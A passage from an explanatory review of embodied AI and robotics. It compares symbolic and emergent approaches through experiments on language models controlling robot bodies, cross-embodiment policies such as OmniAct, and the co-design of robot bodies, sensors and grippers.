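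Pezzulo and colleagues' argument is compatible with that of Mollo and Millière, since a state of a system could refer to a glass even if the system understands little about glasses. Whether testing requires a body is harder to settle. A program that submits a proof to an automatic checker and tries something else when the proof fails is also acting and learning from the result. In mathematics, then, a system without a body can do at least part of what Pezzulo and colleagues require. Their argument is stronger for physical action. If it is right, a model that has never moved will be poor at judging the effects of its own movements.

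### Language models in control of a body

*HumanCLAW* (Siyao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested nearly this prediction by giving nine vision-language models control of a simulated human body. Each model had to find an object in an unfamiliar house, walk to within 20 centimetres of it and, if it was a bed, couch or toilet, sit on it. The models had no training for this task. Every half second, a model received the view from the body's eyes and notes on its recent steps, then chose a movement, such as walking a certain distance, turning by some angle or sitting at a given height. Other software carried out the movement and kept the body balanced, although walls and furniture could block it.

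The best model, Gemini 3.1, found and reported the object in 64.9% of 1,218 attempts, and reached it and stopped in 42.4%. It succeeded in 16.8% of the 597 attempts that required sitting. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3.4%, and four of the nine models succeeded in 0.2% or less.

The models mostly failed at judging where their bodies were, rather than at recognising objects. Gemini 3.1 had the object clearly in view in 69.9% of attempts and reported seeing it in about 65%. Among the attempts in which a model found the object but failed to reach it, the model stopped too far away in 30%, arrived but kept going in 20%, and kept trying to walk forward while stuck against an obstacle in 14%. Of the 726 attempts in which a model reached a seat, 513 still failed, and in 58% of those failures the body sat down with no seat beneath it.

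Siyao and colleagues conclude that the models lack "embodied self-awareness", because training on questions about images teaches them to describe a scene but not to keep track of a body in it. The experiment cannot fully separate a lack of knowledge from a lack of sensation because, as Siyao and colleagues acknowledge, the models received no signal when the body touched something and no information about the position of its limbs. The models also failed partly because they made poor use of the information they had. In a smaller test with the model Gemma 4, a separate check reviewed each proposed movement, for instance by testing whether the body was in position to sit. Without this check, success at reaching the object fell from 27% to 2%.

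#### An explicit account of one robot's body

Lou, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Body*, used software called KnowBody to give GPT-6 some of the missing knowledge while it controlled a physical robot arm. KnowBody keeps a description of the arm that the model can consult: how the camera's view shifts when the arm moves, where the working parts are, and whether the arm can follow a proposed path. The initial information about movement came from a recording of the arm putting bread in a basket.

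Writing with a pen shows why this helps. The robot's commands set the position of a fixed point on the hand, but the ink comes out at the tip of the pen. KnowBody works out the command from the formula

*p = x − Rr*

- *x* is the position where the tip should be.
- *r* is the offset from the fixed point to the tip, measured relative to the hand.
- *R* is a rotation that turns this offset to match the hand's orientation.
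- *p* is the position to command.

If the tip is 12 centimetres from the fixed point and the pen points straight down, the fixed point has to be 12 centimetres above the paper. If the hand tilts 30 degrees, the fixed point has to be 10.4 centimetres above the paper and 6 centimetres to one side of the tip. A model that left out this offset would drive the pen into the table, however accurately it could reproduce the shapes of the digits.

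The researchers compared KnowBody with the same GPT-6 running in OpenAI's standard Codex software:

| Task | GPT-6 with Codex | GPT-6 with KnowBody |
|---|---|---|
| Putting a toy duck in a box | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Pushing an apple onto a sheet of paper | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Writing a digit | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Pouring water between bottles | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Total | 4 of 16 (25%) | 12 of 16 (75%) |

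Four attempts per task are too few for precise rates, and KnowBody also adds other help, such as a separate check on whether a task is finished. The account of the body can be revised, but no revisions carried over between attempts in this comparison, so learning from earlier attempts cannot explain the improvement. In another experiment, the software kept what it learned, and the number of decisions the model needed fell by 29% to 53% between the first and fifth successes at each task.

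This work can be read as supporting both approaches. An explicit description supplied much of what the model lacked, and an engineer could replace it for another arm without retraining GPT-6, which fits the symbolic approach. But part of the description came from the arm's own movements, as the emergent approach predicts, and what the system learns from experience depends on that description. If a finger turns out to be a centimetre longer than described, a push that seemed to stop a centimetre short of an object may have touched it, so a rule based on that push could be wrong. KnowBody records which facts about the body each rule depends on, and rechecks the rule when those facts change.

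For comparison, Lou and colleagues ran π0.5-DROID, a policy trained on robot demonstrations. Without further training for these tasks, it put the duck in the box in 19 of 20 attempts but never succeeded at writing or pouring.

#### Learning to use a humanoid

*HITCH* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts knowledge of the body into the network itself. It connects Qwen3.8-27B, a vision-language model, to the Unitree G1 humanoid robot. The model can pick a point in the camera image and receive that point's measured position in space. It can then set the height of the robot's pelvis, the lean of its torso, the path of each hand and where it walks.

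The researchers tested the model on six tasks from SIMPLE, a set of simulated humanoid tasks, after different kinds of training:

| Training on the humanoid | Success on SIMPLE |
|---|---|
| None | 3.3% |
| Five other tasks, with 500 demonstrations each | 51.1% |
| Five demonstrations of each SIMPLE task | 90.0% |
| Both | 95.0% |

Qwen3.8-Max, a much larger model with no training on the humanoid, reached at most 12.2%, so general ability did not make up for the lack of training. The 51.1% result shows that some knowledge of how to use a body carries over between tasks. From the other tasks, such as carrying boxes and opening doors, the model learned where to stand, how low to crouch and how far to lean. However, a few examples of the right tasks are enough to get most of the way to 95%. The broader training mattered more on HumanoidArena, a separate set of tasks for which the model had no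 examples. It raised success there from 16.3% to 42.5%, while ten demonstrations of each SIMPLE task raised it only to 18.8%.

The model also needed a way to measure distances. When Lu and colleagues trained and tested it on the five other tasks without the measuring tool, its success rate on SIMPLE was 2.8%, compared with 51.1% with the tool. On a physical G1, the model with the tool carried a box between tables in 13 of 20 attempts and walked around obstacles to a goal in 6 of 10, with no training on real images.

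The demonstrations came from programs that the researchers wrote with help from another language model, Claude Opus 5.5. These programs chose where the robot should stand using a precomputed map of what its hands could reach in each posture. The trained model was never given the map and had to learn from the demonstrations where the robot should stand. Like Xiaomi's policy, it gained useful knowledge of a body without trying any movements of its own during training.

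Hoffmann and Patni call robots run by large models "weakly embodied", because the thinking happens in the model and the body merely carries out commands. They also object that such systems rarely exploit the mechanics of the body. This objection largely holds for all three experiments. The shape of the body determines what information the model needs, but the body takes over little of the model's work, unlike the bodies of McGeer's walking machines, which did much of what a controller would otherwise do. In HITCH, the language model takes seconds to make each decision, while a separate controller adjusts the robot's joints 50 times a second to keep it upright.

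## OmniAct: one policy for a million robot arms

Engineers now train *cross-embodiment policies*, single networks that control many different robots, and some of these networks work on robots they have never controlled before. This is surprising if a robot's knowledge consists of regularities in how its own body interacts with the world, because a controller that works on one robot should then fail on another with different joints. Hoffmann and Patni ask how one large model can run cars, legged robots and robot arms if bodies shape thought and different bodies therefore need different brains.

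Their answer is that the early policies of this kind hardly dealt with bodies at all.

### Leaving the body out

*Open X-Embodiment* (O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues, 2023) pooled more than a million recordings from 22 kinds of robot and trained policies on data from nine robot arms. The policies produced seven numbers for every arm: three for the gripper's position, three for its orientation and one for how far it was open. Other software calculated how the joints should move.

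Even these numbers did not mean the same thing on every robot. O'Neill and colleagues did not align the coordinate systems, and the numbers were positions for some robots and speeds for others, so the same output could cause very different movements. Pooling the data still improved performance on several of the robots. But Hoffmann and Patni point out that the project had not yet studied robots outside the training data. They also object that such policies ignore forces and send only 3 to 10 commands a second. They think the policies could be shared because the embodiment was shallow.

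Leaving the body out can still work well. In *Cloak*, Piseno, Tevet and Liu (2026) trained a policy on recordings from one arm with one two-fingered gripper. They blocked out the gripper in the wrist camera's images so that the policy would not rely on the gripper's appearance. On a new robot, software blocks out the new gripper and converts fingertip positions between the two bodies. The policy scored 88.0% for progress through four kinds of task with its original gripper and 81.8% with a five-fingered hand it had never used. A policy without the blocking scored 54.4% with the hand.

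The hand used only its thumb and middle finger, as a gripper, so the experiment did not test most of what a hand can do. The conversion software also needs the exact geometry of both bodies, so the system still contains knowledge of the body, which an engineer has put outside the network.

### A checklist for embodiment

To judge how embodied such systems are, Hoffmann and Patni compare them with six principles from earlier research on embodied robots.

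| Principle | Their verdict on robots run by large models |
|---|---|
| Behaviour comes from the interaction of controller, body and surroundings. | The model produces the behaviour and can plan a whole task by itself. |
| The shape of the body makes control easier. | Simple arms and wheeled bases leave little to exploit, and the model does not deal with their joints. |
| The shape and placement of sensors make perception easier. | The models need more or less standard camera images. |
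| Well-chosen movements make perception easier. | The models use no further training, or learn from recordings that a human operator made. |
| Many loosely connected processes run side by side at different speeds. | A single loop connects sensors to motors. |
| Controller, sensors and body match in complexity and share the work. | A gigantic network drives a simple body through a few numbers. |

The house fly's eye illustrates the principle about sensors. Its facets are closer together towards the front, where the scene moves more slowly as the fly travels forward. This spacing compensates for the slower movement, so the same motion-detecting circuit can serve the whole eye. A network built for ordinary photographs would not benefit from this arrangement.

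Hoffmann and Patni also describe a trade-off they call fundamental. The more the robots vary, and the more of their sensors and joints a model represents, the less each robot can gain from sharing the model. They see only partial solutions, such as hiding the body or using one standard robot.

### Making and filtering the arms

In *OmniAct*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave a policy a description of every joint instead of hiding the body from it. They trained the policy on a vast range of simulated arms, hoping it would learn how the right movement depends on the body.

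A program generated each arm from a random number, which determined the arm's joints, the lengths and masses of its parts, the strength of its motors and its appearance. Of these candidates, 84.4% failed because their parts collided with one another. The program then checked whether each remaining arm could bring its gripper into typical grasping positions around randomly chosen objects, and 97.5% could not. About one candidate in 256 passed both checks.

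Candidates with eight joints passed about 40 times as often as those with six, at 0.653% compared with 0.016%. An arm needs six degrees of freedom to put its gripper at any position and angle within its range, and limits on the joints take away some of that freedom.

A planner then attempted two tasks with each surviving arm in simulated scenes. Across all the arms, the tasks were picking things up, opening and closing things, and three kinds of pick-and-place. The planner used the arm's geometry to find a possible next movement towards a desired gripper position, and repeated this until the attempt succeeded or failed. About 35% of attempts succeeded, whether the arm had six, seven or eight joints, and Fan and colleagues kept only those. The dataset contains 1,029,605 recordings, or about 2,740 hours, from 800,196 arms, fewer than the million manipulators in the paper's title.

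Earlier simulated data used grasps from above that suited one arm. Fan and colleagues instead rotated the grasps at random and accepted any the arm could carry out. The recordings therefore contain information about which grasps are possible for which bodies.

### How the network receives a body

OmniAct describes an arm as a graph whose nodes are the joints, the fingertips and a few other marked points. The network receives the number of links between each pair of nodes. For each joint, it also receives the joint's type, its position in space, the direction in which it turns or slides, and its current setting.

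The setting needs a common scale because joints have different ranges. OmniAct uses

*p = κ(q − c)*

- *q* is the joint's current position.
- *c* is the midpoint of its range.
- *κ* converts the result to radians for a turning joint or to tenths of a metre for a sliding one.

A joint that turns between −30 and 150 degrees has its midpoint at 60 degrees. If it is at 90 degrees, *p* is 30 degrees, or 0.52 radians. If a sliding joint with a range of 10 centimetres has moved out by 8 centimetres, it is 3 centimetres past its midpoint, so *p* is 0.3.

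The network receives a separate set of positions for each camera, measured relative to that camera. If the camera sees the elbow 40 centimetres to the left of a cup, the elbow's coordinates and the image of the cup share the same viewpoint. Earlier policies often received a description of the robot that was not connected to the scene. OmniAct requires someone to measure exactly where the cameras are.

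The network has 12 slots for nodes. An arm with nine nodes leaves the first three slots empty, so the gripper is always in the last slot, however many joints the arm has.

### How it predicts movements

For every joint, the network predicts small movements for the next 31 time steps. It also predicts how the gripper's position and angle should change, and the robot uses both predictions. After eight steps, the robot discards the remaining predictions and takes new pictures, and the network predicts again.

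The network makes its predictions by a method called flow matching, which turns random numbers into a movement. During training, a program mixes the correct movement *y* with a random number *ε*:

*x = (1 − s)ε + sy*

Here *s* runs from 0 to 1, so *x* starts as pure noise and ends as the correct movement. The network receives *x*, *s*, the pictures, the instruction and the description of the arm, and learns to output *y* − *ε*, the direction from the noise to the movement.

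If the correct value for one joint is 0.4 and the random number is −0.6, the network should output the difference, 1.0, at every stage. When it later controls a robot, it isn't given the correct value, so it starts from a random number and moves in small steps in the direction it predicts. If its predictions are right, four equal steps from −0.6 lead through −0.35, −0.10 and 0.15 to 0.40.

The random start is useful when a task has several good solutions. If a robot could grasp a box from above or from the side, a network that learned the average might approach at 45 degrees and miss. With flow matching, one random start can lead to the grasp from above and another to the grasp from the side.

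### Results on unfamiliar arms

Fan and colleagues reserved 5% of the arms and 5% of the scenes, and did not train on any recording that involved either. Many arms had only one recording, so leaving out a scene could also remove an unreserved arm. In total, 18.3% of the arms were absent from training. The main test used 2,000 episodes in which both the arm and the scene were new.

The most informative comparison is with a policy that learned from the same simulated recordings and also had three camera views, but received no description of the arm. The other policies in the table trained on real arms.

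| Policy | New simulated arms | Real Franka arm | Real OpenYAM arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniAct | 63.0% | 14 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Same recordings, no description of the arm | 57.9% | 11 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| MolmoAct2, with a separate version for each real arm | 14.7% (Franka version) | 14 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| π0.5, trained for the Franka | 17.8% | 13 of 20 | Failed or unsafe every time |

π0.5 and MolmoAct2 scored low on the simulated arms, which shows how badly a policy for one arm can do on others. Their scores are less useful for judging OmniAct's design, because neither policy had trained on such a range of bodies.

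Fan and colleagues also tested GPT-6 Astra, the general-purpose model that did well in mathematics. On the three kinds of task that both systems attempted, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 41.1% of the time and OmniAct 64.7%. With twice as many steps, GPT-6 Astra reached 54.8%, because it kept trying different solutions after a failure. It had far fewer attempts than OmniAct, and its scores have a standard error of about six percentage points. Its result is still impressive for a model not built to control arms. OmniAct's network has 400 million adjustable values, which is small by current standards.

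The two physical arms had to pick up an object and put it in a container. OmniAct had not been trained on either arm. It matched or nearly matched the policies trained specifically for the Franka, the best of which succeeded 15 times.

The OpenYAM is a harder test because it is so unusual. It reaches only 0.76 metres, a shorter reach than about 99% of the training arms have, and it had a fine-tipped gripper that none of the policies had used. The policy without a description of the arm never succeeded on the OpenYAM, although it had succeeded 11 times out of 20 on the Franka, which is much more like the training arms.

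*What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026) reviewed 232 works and found that only a few systems had controlled a new arm without further training, each on a few pairs of arms. Fan and colleagues' physical test adds little to that evidence because it used only two arms. Their simulated test is far larger, but the same program generated the training arms and the test arms, so a new arm in that test is often similar to one the policy was trained on.

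### What the parts contribute

Fan and colleagues retrained the policy with parts of the method missing and tested each version on the same simulated arms.

| Version | Success |
|---|---|
| Complete | 63.0% |
| Half of the training arms | 56.5% |
| One eighth of the training arms | 36.2% |
| No description of the arm | 57.9% |
| No description, and only the wrist camera | 21.1% |

In simulation, the description adds only about five percentage points. The policy can work out much of what it needs from the current joint positions and from the pictures, which show the arm. Fan and colleagues suggest that training on many arms prepares the policy for similar ones, while the description helps with arms at the edge of the training range. The OpenYAM result fits this explanation, but it comes from one arm and 20 attempts. Testing the policies on physical arms that differ to varying degrees from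 those in training would show whether the pattern is general.

OmniAct represents every joint, and the policy still works better on new arms when it trains on more bodies. This seems to contradict Hoffmann and Patni's trade-off, but the arms differ from one another far less than the robots they had in mind. All the arms use ordinary cameras, and none has touch sensors.

It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the variety of arms. There was little more than one recording per arm, so a version with an eighth of the arms also had roughly an eighth of the recordings.

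### Grasps that change with the body

Fan and colleagues also observed that the OpenYAM's grasp depended on the object. It picked up a cube from above, but for a knife lying flat it levelled its gripper with the table and closed on the blade from the side.

The angle of approach also depended on the body. When an object was close, the OpenYAM and a second arm, the Lite6, both approached it from above. When the object was at the edge of the Lite6's short reach, the Lite6 approached from the side, with its gripper about 20 degrees from the table. The OpenYAM could easily reach that far and still approached from above.

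The OpenYAM also has a long final section before its gripper. When the object and the container were close together, the robot sometimes held this section horizontally and swung the gripper across instead of lifting the object and lowering it. Fan and colleagues think this probably comes from the varied grasps in the training data. They do not say how often the robots did any of these things, so the observations show that the policy can adapt its movements to the body but not how reliably.

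### What this means for the two approaches

The grasps support part of the emergent argument. The right way to pick up an object depends on the body that picks it up, so a policy that is given only the gripper's target lacks relevant information about that body. Metta and colleagues made the same point when they argued that different bodies give objects different affordances.

OmniAct receives a description of the robot's body as a list of numbers. The same program reads these numbers for any arm, much as Shakey's planner would have read new operators if someone had given the robot an arm. OmniAct can therefore move to another body without relearning, if it receives a new description. The language models benefited in a similar way when separate software gave them a description of a robot arm.

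Hoffmann and Patni's point about different brains is still partly right, because different bodies do need different control. Given a description of one arm, the network acts as a controller for that arm, and given another description, it acts as a different controller. But OmniAct contradicts the stronger idea that each body has to acquire its controller through its own history.

The source of the training data weakens the emergent case further. The planner calculated the movements from each arm's geometry, and OmniAct learned from recordings of those movements, as Xiaomi's policy learned from recordings of people. OmniAct never tried a movement of its own during training. Everything it learned about how short and long arms differ came from facts an engineer can write down before the arm is built.

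OmniAct's success supports the claim that a designer can describe a body in advance. Like the success of language models, though, it doesn't support writing skills by hand, since nobody wrote a rule that short arms should approach distant objects from the side.

On Hoffmann and Patni's checklist, OmniAct does better than the policies they reviewed in one respect, because it controls individual joints and can use the shape of an arm. In most other respects it has the same weaknesses, since it uses standard cameras, learns from recordings and runs one main loop. Its description of the body includes positions and directions of movement but not mass or stiffness, although both varied among the training arms. Springy legs or soft fingers, which perform part of a task through their mechanics, would be much harder to describe this way.

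The policy has also been tried only on single arms with grippers. *HoloBrain-0.5 Technical Report* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that takes similar descriptions as input and covers a wider range of robots. After learning five tasks on one arm, HoloBrain-0.5 was tested on a closely related arm without any demonstrations of those tasks on the second arm, and its average progress score was 63.28%. For the Unitree G1 humanoid, which was not in the original training data, the researchers added demonstrations on that robot. HoloBrain-0.5 then scored 70.24% on three tasks, while π0.5 scored 11.00%. The description made a new kind of body easier to learn, but the experiment does not show that a description could replace practice data from that body.

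### One policy for many legged robots

Walking is a harder test of a shared policy because it depends more on mechanics. In *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025), Ai, Dai and colleagues generated 1,012 simulated robots with two, four or six legs, and used 817 of them for training. They trained a separate controller for each robot by trial and error, then trained one network to imitate all the controllers. Like OmniAct, the network received a description of each joint.

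The more robots the network trained on, the better it controlled new ones. The improvement levelled off at about 100 bodies for robots with four or six legs, but continued for humanoids. Ai and colleagues also separated the effect of more varied robots from the effect of more data, which the OmniAct experiment did not do. When they kept only 5% of the training robots, adding more recordings from each soon stopped helping, so variety mattered more than quantity for controlling new bodies.

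The network also controlled two physical robots that it had not trained on. The four-legged Unitree Go2 walked on grass, gravel and cobblestones, and when the researchers restricted one of its rear knees, it walked with a stable limp. The Unitree H1 humanoid walked less well, and only on a flat laboratory floor.

The simulated bodies varied in shape, joints and range of movement, but their mass distribution and joint resistance differed only between the three classes of robot. McGeer's passive walkers were sensitive to small changes in both.

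Xue, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable and General Whole-Body Control for Cross-Humanoid Locomotion*, did vary the masses. They trained a policy, XHugWBC, on random variations of one humanoid, with between 12 and 32 working joints. The policy receives the layout of the joints and a record of the last five time steps, but not the masses. It can detect a heavy leg only by how the weight affects the robot's movement, so here some information about the body still has to come from acting.

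Without further training, the policy kept 12 new humanoids upright in every simulated trial and controlled seven physical ones. But it earned only about 85% of the reward that specialist policies earned on the robots they were trained for. Its average error in forward speed was 0.084 metres per second, compared with 0.060 for the specialists.

The missing 15% or so roughly measures how much good walking depends on knowledge of a particular body. When Xue and colleagues trained the shared policy further on a single robot, it scored about 10% higher than the specialist and learned faster than a policy trained from scratch, because what it had learned from other bodies helped it learn the details of this one.

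A shared policy can beat specialists even without that extra training. In *RecMorph*, Rao, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained one policy on four models of four-legged robot, and its error in following speed commands was 43.5% lower than that of separate policies for each model. This was an easier test than Xue and colleagues' because the shared policy had trained on all four models. The separate policies also used a simpler network, so some of the advantage may come from network design rather than from sharing experience between bodies.

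## Choosing a body: what each approach tells a robot designer

OmniAct's policy has to work with whatever arm it receives, but a robot designer can choose the body. Under the emergent approach, the designer should choose it early, because it affects what the robot can learn. In *Embodied intelligence via learning and evolution*, Gupta, Savarese and colleagues (2021) tested this idea with simulated bodies that evolved over generations while each individual learned to control its own. Researchers have since designed bodies and controllers together for physical robots.

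### Bodies that evolve, controllers that learn

Each simulated body had a sphere for a head and up to ten cylindrical limbs, with motor-driven hinges between them. The search worked as follows:

1. A program generated 576 different bodies. A neural network learned to control each one by trial and error over 5 million steps, and its performance at the end of training became the body's score.
2. The program picked four bodies at random and copied the one with the highest score, making a change such as an extra limb, a longer limb or a joint with a different range.
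3. A new network learned to control the copy from scratch. The copy inherited its parent's body but none of its parent's skill.
4. The copy joined the population, and the oldest body left it.

Many processors repeated the last three steps in parallel. A run trained about 4,000 bodies over roughly ten generations in less than 16 hours, for a total of 20 billion steps of practice. But the search tried only a tiny fraction of the about 10¹⁸ possible bodies.

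Gupta and colleagues ran the search in three environments. On flat ground, a body only had to move forward as far as possible. Rough ground added hills, steps and rubble in a new arrangement each time. In the hardest environment, the body also had to push a box across rough ground to a target. Bodies from rough ground tended to be longer and lower than those from flat ground, and the box-pushers developed pincer-like arms that reached forward.

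The researchers then took the ten best bodies from each terrain and had new networks learn eight other tasks with them, such as running back and forth, climbing a slope and moving a ball. Every network started from scratch, so any difference in performance came from the bodies. The box-pushers did better than the flat-ground bodies on seven of the eight tasks. With only a fifth of the practice, both groups from rough ground did better than the flat-ground group on all eight. However, some of these tasks were close to what the bodies had evolved to do. Two involved pushing a box or a ball, which pincers obviously help with.

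Later generations also learned faster, even though the search selected bodies only for their final performance. Among the ancestors of the 100 best bodies, the practice needed to reach a fixed standard fell by half within ten generations. In one line that evolved on flat ground, the eighth-generation body matched its first-generation ancestor's final performance in a fifth of the time and eventually performed twice as well. Biologists call this the Baldwin effect, in which descendants inherit traits that make it easier to learn a skill their ancestors learned slowly.

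Gupta and colleagues suggest a mechanical explanation. Later bodies used less energy for the same result and were more likely to stay upright without control, so their networks had less to learn, as with the robots based on passive walkers. The bodies that used less energy did learn faster, but this is a correlation, because the researchers did not vary energy use while keeping the rest of the body the same.

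The results are good evidence that a body affects how quickly and how well a system learns, but they are little evidence about perception, because the networks received the height of the surrounding ground and the position of the box as numbers instead of camera images. A well-adapted body also may not count as knowledge. Gomila and Müller (2012), in *Challenges for Artificial Cognitive Systems*, define a cognitive system as one that learns from its own experience and uses what it learns flexibly to achieve its goals. By their definition, pincers make box-pushing easier to learn but are not knowledge about boxes. A designer can leave that question open, because a body that shortens training is useful either way.

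### Joint design on physical robots

Engineers commonly choose a humanoid's body by intuition and experience, separately from training its controller, according to *Toward Physical Recursive Self-Improvement* (2025). In principle, searching over both bodies and controllers can't do worse than searching over controllers alone, because the original body is still one of the options, but the larger search takes longer and may miss the best combination.

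In *Learning Purposeful Co-designs of Bio-inspired Quadrupedal Robots*, Boekel, Ding and Della Santina (2026) describe a physical example, a four-legged robot called Dogger. Each leg has three segments and a spring that helps the knee motor. Five numbers describe a design: the lengths of the three segments, the stiffness of the spring and the angle at which it starts to pull. The researchers trained one controller on thousands of simulated designs, with these numbers as input. They then kept the controller fixed and used a search program to look for the design that used the least energy per metre.

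They did this for two tasks: walking an inspection route with stops, and carrying a 2-kilogram load in various directions. On the physical robot, the chosen designs used 18.6% less energy on the inspection task and 35.7% less on the carrying task than a design with mid-range legs and disconnected springs. The electronics used about half of the energy regardless of the leg design, so the percentage saving on walking itself was larger.

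In simulation, the springs mattered more for inspection and the leg lengths more for carrying:

| What the search could change | Energy saved, inspection | Energy saved, carrying |
|---|---|---|
| Leg lengths only | 1.1% | 24.0% |
| Springs only | 7.3% | 16.3% |
| Both | 12.6% | 34.0% |

Boekel and colleagues also repeated the search with two other combinations of controller and search method, which produced substantially different bodies. One combination used 4% less energy on the inspection task than the original method. This complicates the advice to choose the body first, since the best body depends partly on what will control it.

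Sinha, Sontakke and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid co-design of Buoyancy-assisted robots for Challenging Locomotion using Gaussian Evolutionary Specialists*, redesigned BALLU, a two-legged robot with one motor per leg, whose helium balloons carry most of its weight. The new design had more lift and its knee springs were four times as stiff, but its legs were almost the same length. It crossed obstacles up to 24 centimetres high, compared with 8 centimetres for the original. A person operated both versions by remote control, so the test shows that the new body was better but doesn't show whether the trained controllers would work on the physical robot.

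*Co-design is powerful and not free* (2025) points out that most research on designing a robot's body and controller together concerns moving around, and that work on handling objects is still at an early stage. One exception is *House of Dextra* (Fay, Djapri and colleagues, 2025), which describes a search for the best robot hand for turning an object in its grip. The team evaluated up to 2,000 designs in simulation and chose one with three fingers, then built that hand and three others for comparison. None had a camera or touch sensors, so the controller received only the hand's design and the positions of its joints.

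The three-fingered hand turned 15 of 17 unfamiliar objects, including pine cones and soft objects, while a humanlike five-fingered hand turned only three. This gives designers a reason not to assume that a human shape is best. It doesn't show that human hands are poorly designed for turning objects, because people can feel the object they are turning and the humanlike robot hand could not. The best shape also depended on the task, and the search favoured five fingers for lifting objects from a table.

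### Two ways to design a robot

The two approaches recommend different procedures:

| Decision | Symbolic approach | Emergent approach |
|---|---|---|
| Where to start | Define the task and describe the objects and actions it involves. | Choose a body and senses suited to the surroundings and the task. |
| Senses | Use any sensors that can supply the descriptions. | Shape and place the sensors so that useful differences are easy to detect. |
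| Controller | Write or install a general reasoning program and connect it through a fixed interface. | Match the controller's complexity to that of the body and senses, and let it learn with that body. |
| Materials | Prefer parts that respond predictably to commands. | Let springs and soft parts do some of the work. |
| Changing the body | Replace the drivers and the descriptions of actions. | Expect the controller to need further learning. |

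Shakey's designers worked much as the symbolic column describes. The iCub's designers followed much of the emergent column when they chose hands and eyes that would let it learn about objects. The symbolic procedure makes the work easier to divide, because one team can improve the planner while another builds an arm. But the interface may leave out a property of the body that would have made the task easy.

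The roboticist Rolf Pfeifer and his colleagues turned the advice from emergent approaches into design principles. One of these, *cheap design*, means using the mechanics of the body and its surroundings so that the controller has less to do. Passive walkers are the extreme case, since they walk without any controller.

The last principle on Hoffmann and Patni's checklist, *ecological balance*, is that a robot's controller, sensors and body should match in complexity and share the work. A gripper that can only open and close cannot roll a pen between its fingers, however large its neural network. But a complicated hand may need only a simple controller if its materials do enough of the adjusting. Hoffmann and Pfeifer describe a hand with 18 degrees of freedom, elastic tendons and soft fingertips. Its controller sends a single command to close, and the fingers adapt to whatever is between them.

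#### Why a fly's eye is uneven

Sensors can reduce the work of a controller too. Some simple geometry shows how the closer spacing of a fly's front facets makes up for the slower movement of the scene ahead. If a fly flies straight along a wall, a mark on the wall crosses its view at the speed

*ω = (v/d) sin²θ*

- *v* is the speed of flight.
- *d* is the distance from the fly to the wall, measured straight out to the side.
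- *θ* is the angle between the direction of flight and the mark.
- *ω* is how fast that angle changes.

When a robot travels at 1 metre per second along a wall 1 metre away, a mark directly to its side moves across its view at about 57 degrees per second. A mark 30 degrees from straight ahead moves at only 14 degrees per second. If neighbouring facets were 4 degrees apart at the side and 1 degree apart at the front, the mark would take about 0.07 seconds to pass from one facet to the next in both places, so a circuit with one built-in delay would suit both.

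Researchers tested the idea with the Eyebot, a robot with 16 light sensors, each in a narrow tube that a motor could turn. An evolutionary search adjusted the angles of the tubes but did not change the neural controller. Hoffmann and Pfeifer report that the robot could keep a constant distance from an obstacle beside it once the tubes were closer together at the front than at the side.

A designer taking the symbolic approach could use an ordinary camera instead and have software divide each measured speed by sin²*θ*. That takes more computation, but the same camera could also read labels or recognise faces. The uneven eye is also less helpful when the robot turns, because turning shifts the whole scene at once. It best suits a small robot that has little computing power and mostly moves forward.

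### Picking up an object of unknown shape

The two procedures lead to very different grippers for the same job. A typical symbolic design has two stiff fingers, a camera and a program that plans each grasp:

1. The camera records the object, and software estimates its shape and position.
2. The program looks for two points where the fingers could press from opposite sides.
3. It checks that the fingers would not slip and that the arm can reach the points without hitting anything.
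4. The arm moves into position and the fingers close.

The check for slipping uses the angle between the line joining the two contact points and a line at right angles to the object's surface. If the object's weight is small enough to ignore, a finger holds as long as

*tan α ≤ μ*

where *α* is that angle and *μ* measures the friction. With *μ* at 0.5, the angle can be up to about 27 degrees. Suppose the program estimates the angle at 20 degrees but the surface is really tilted by another 10. The plan passes the check, and the object slips out. The method therefore depends on a good estimate of the shape, which is hard to get for a shiny or transparent object, or for the side that the camera cannot see.

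In *Universal Robotic Gripper based on the Jamming of Granular Material*, Brown, Rodenberg and colleagues (2010) removed the need for that estimate by replacing the fingers with an elastic bag of loose grains, such as ground coffee. An arm presses the bag onto an object, and the grains flow around it. A pump then sucks out the air, which packs the grains together until the bag is stiff. The bag grips by friction and by locking around the object's shape, and also by suction if it seals against a smooth surface.

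| | Stiff fingers with grasp planning | Jamming gripper |
|---|---|---|
| Moving parts | Two fingers and a motor | A bag of grains and a vacuum pump |
| What it must sense | The object's position and shape | The object's position |
| What it must compute | Contact points for each new object | Where to press and when to start the pump |
| Typical failure | The shape estimate is wrong and the object slips | The bag cannot get a hold on a thin, flat object |

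The jamming gripper picked up objects as different as steel springs and raw eggs. It also kept each object's orientation, so the robot could put the object down facing the same way. But in tests with printed shapes, it could not lift a thin disk, because a disk lying flat gives the gripper's bag little to close around.

Published results do not show which gripper succeeds more often. Hoffmann and Pfeifer compare them by how much information each needs in advance, and their figures for the jamming gripper are holding forces. *Bio‐Inspired Soft Grippers Based on Impactive Gripping* reports that adding positive air pressure in a later version made the jamming gripper up to 85% more reliable and up to 25% more tolerant of errors, but these relative improvements do not show how often it succeeded. A fair test would have both grippers try the same unfamiliar objects, including some thin ones, in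 the same positions. Gripping remains the main use of jamming in soft robots, according to *Granular Jamming in Soft Robotics*.

The bag does only part of a planner's work. The robot still has to find the object and move the arm over it. The bag also provides no information about the shape of what it is holding, which matters if the next step is to cut with a knife or put a key in a lock. For those tasks, the robot needs fingers and a program that can locate the handle.

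Good materials can also help a gripper with fingers. Hoffmann and Pfeifer describe an artificial skin with small ridges over a single force sensor. When an object slips, each ridge produces a peak in the sensor's signal, and the number of peaks per second is the slipping speed divided by the distance between ridges. If the ridges are 4 millimetres apart and the sensor registers five peaks a second, the object is slipping at 20 millimetres a second. The same kind of sensor under flat skin did not detect the slipping. A robot hand with the ridged skin used the signal to steady its grip. This could rescue a planned grasp that began with a poor estimate of the object's shape.

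### A general model above a fast controller

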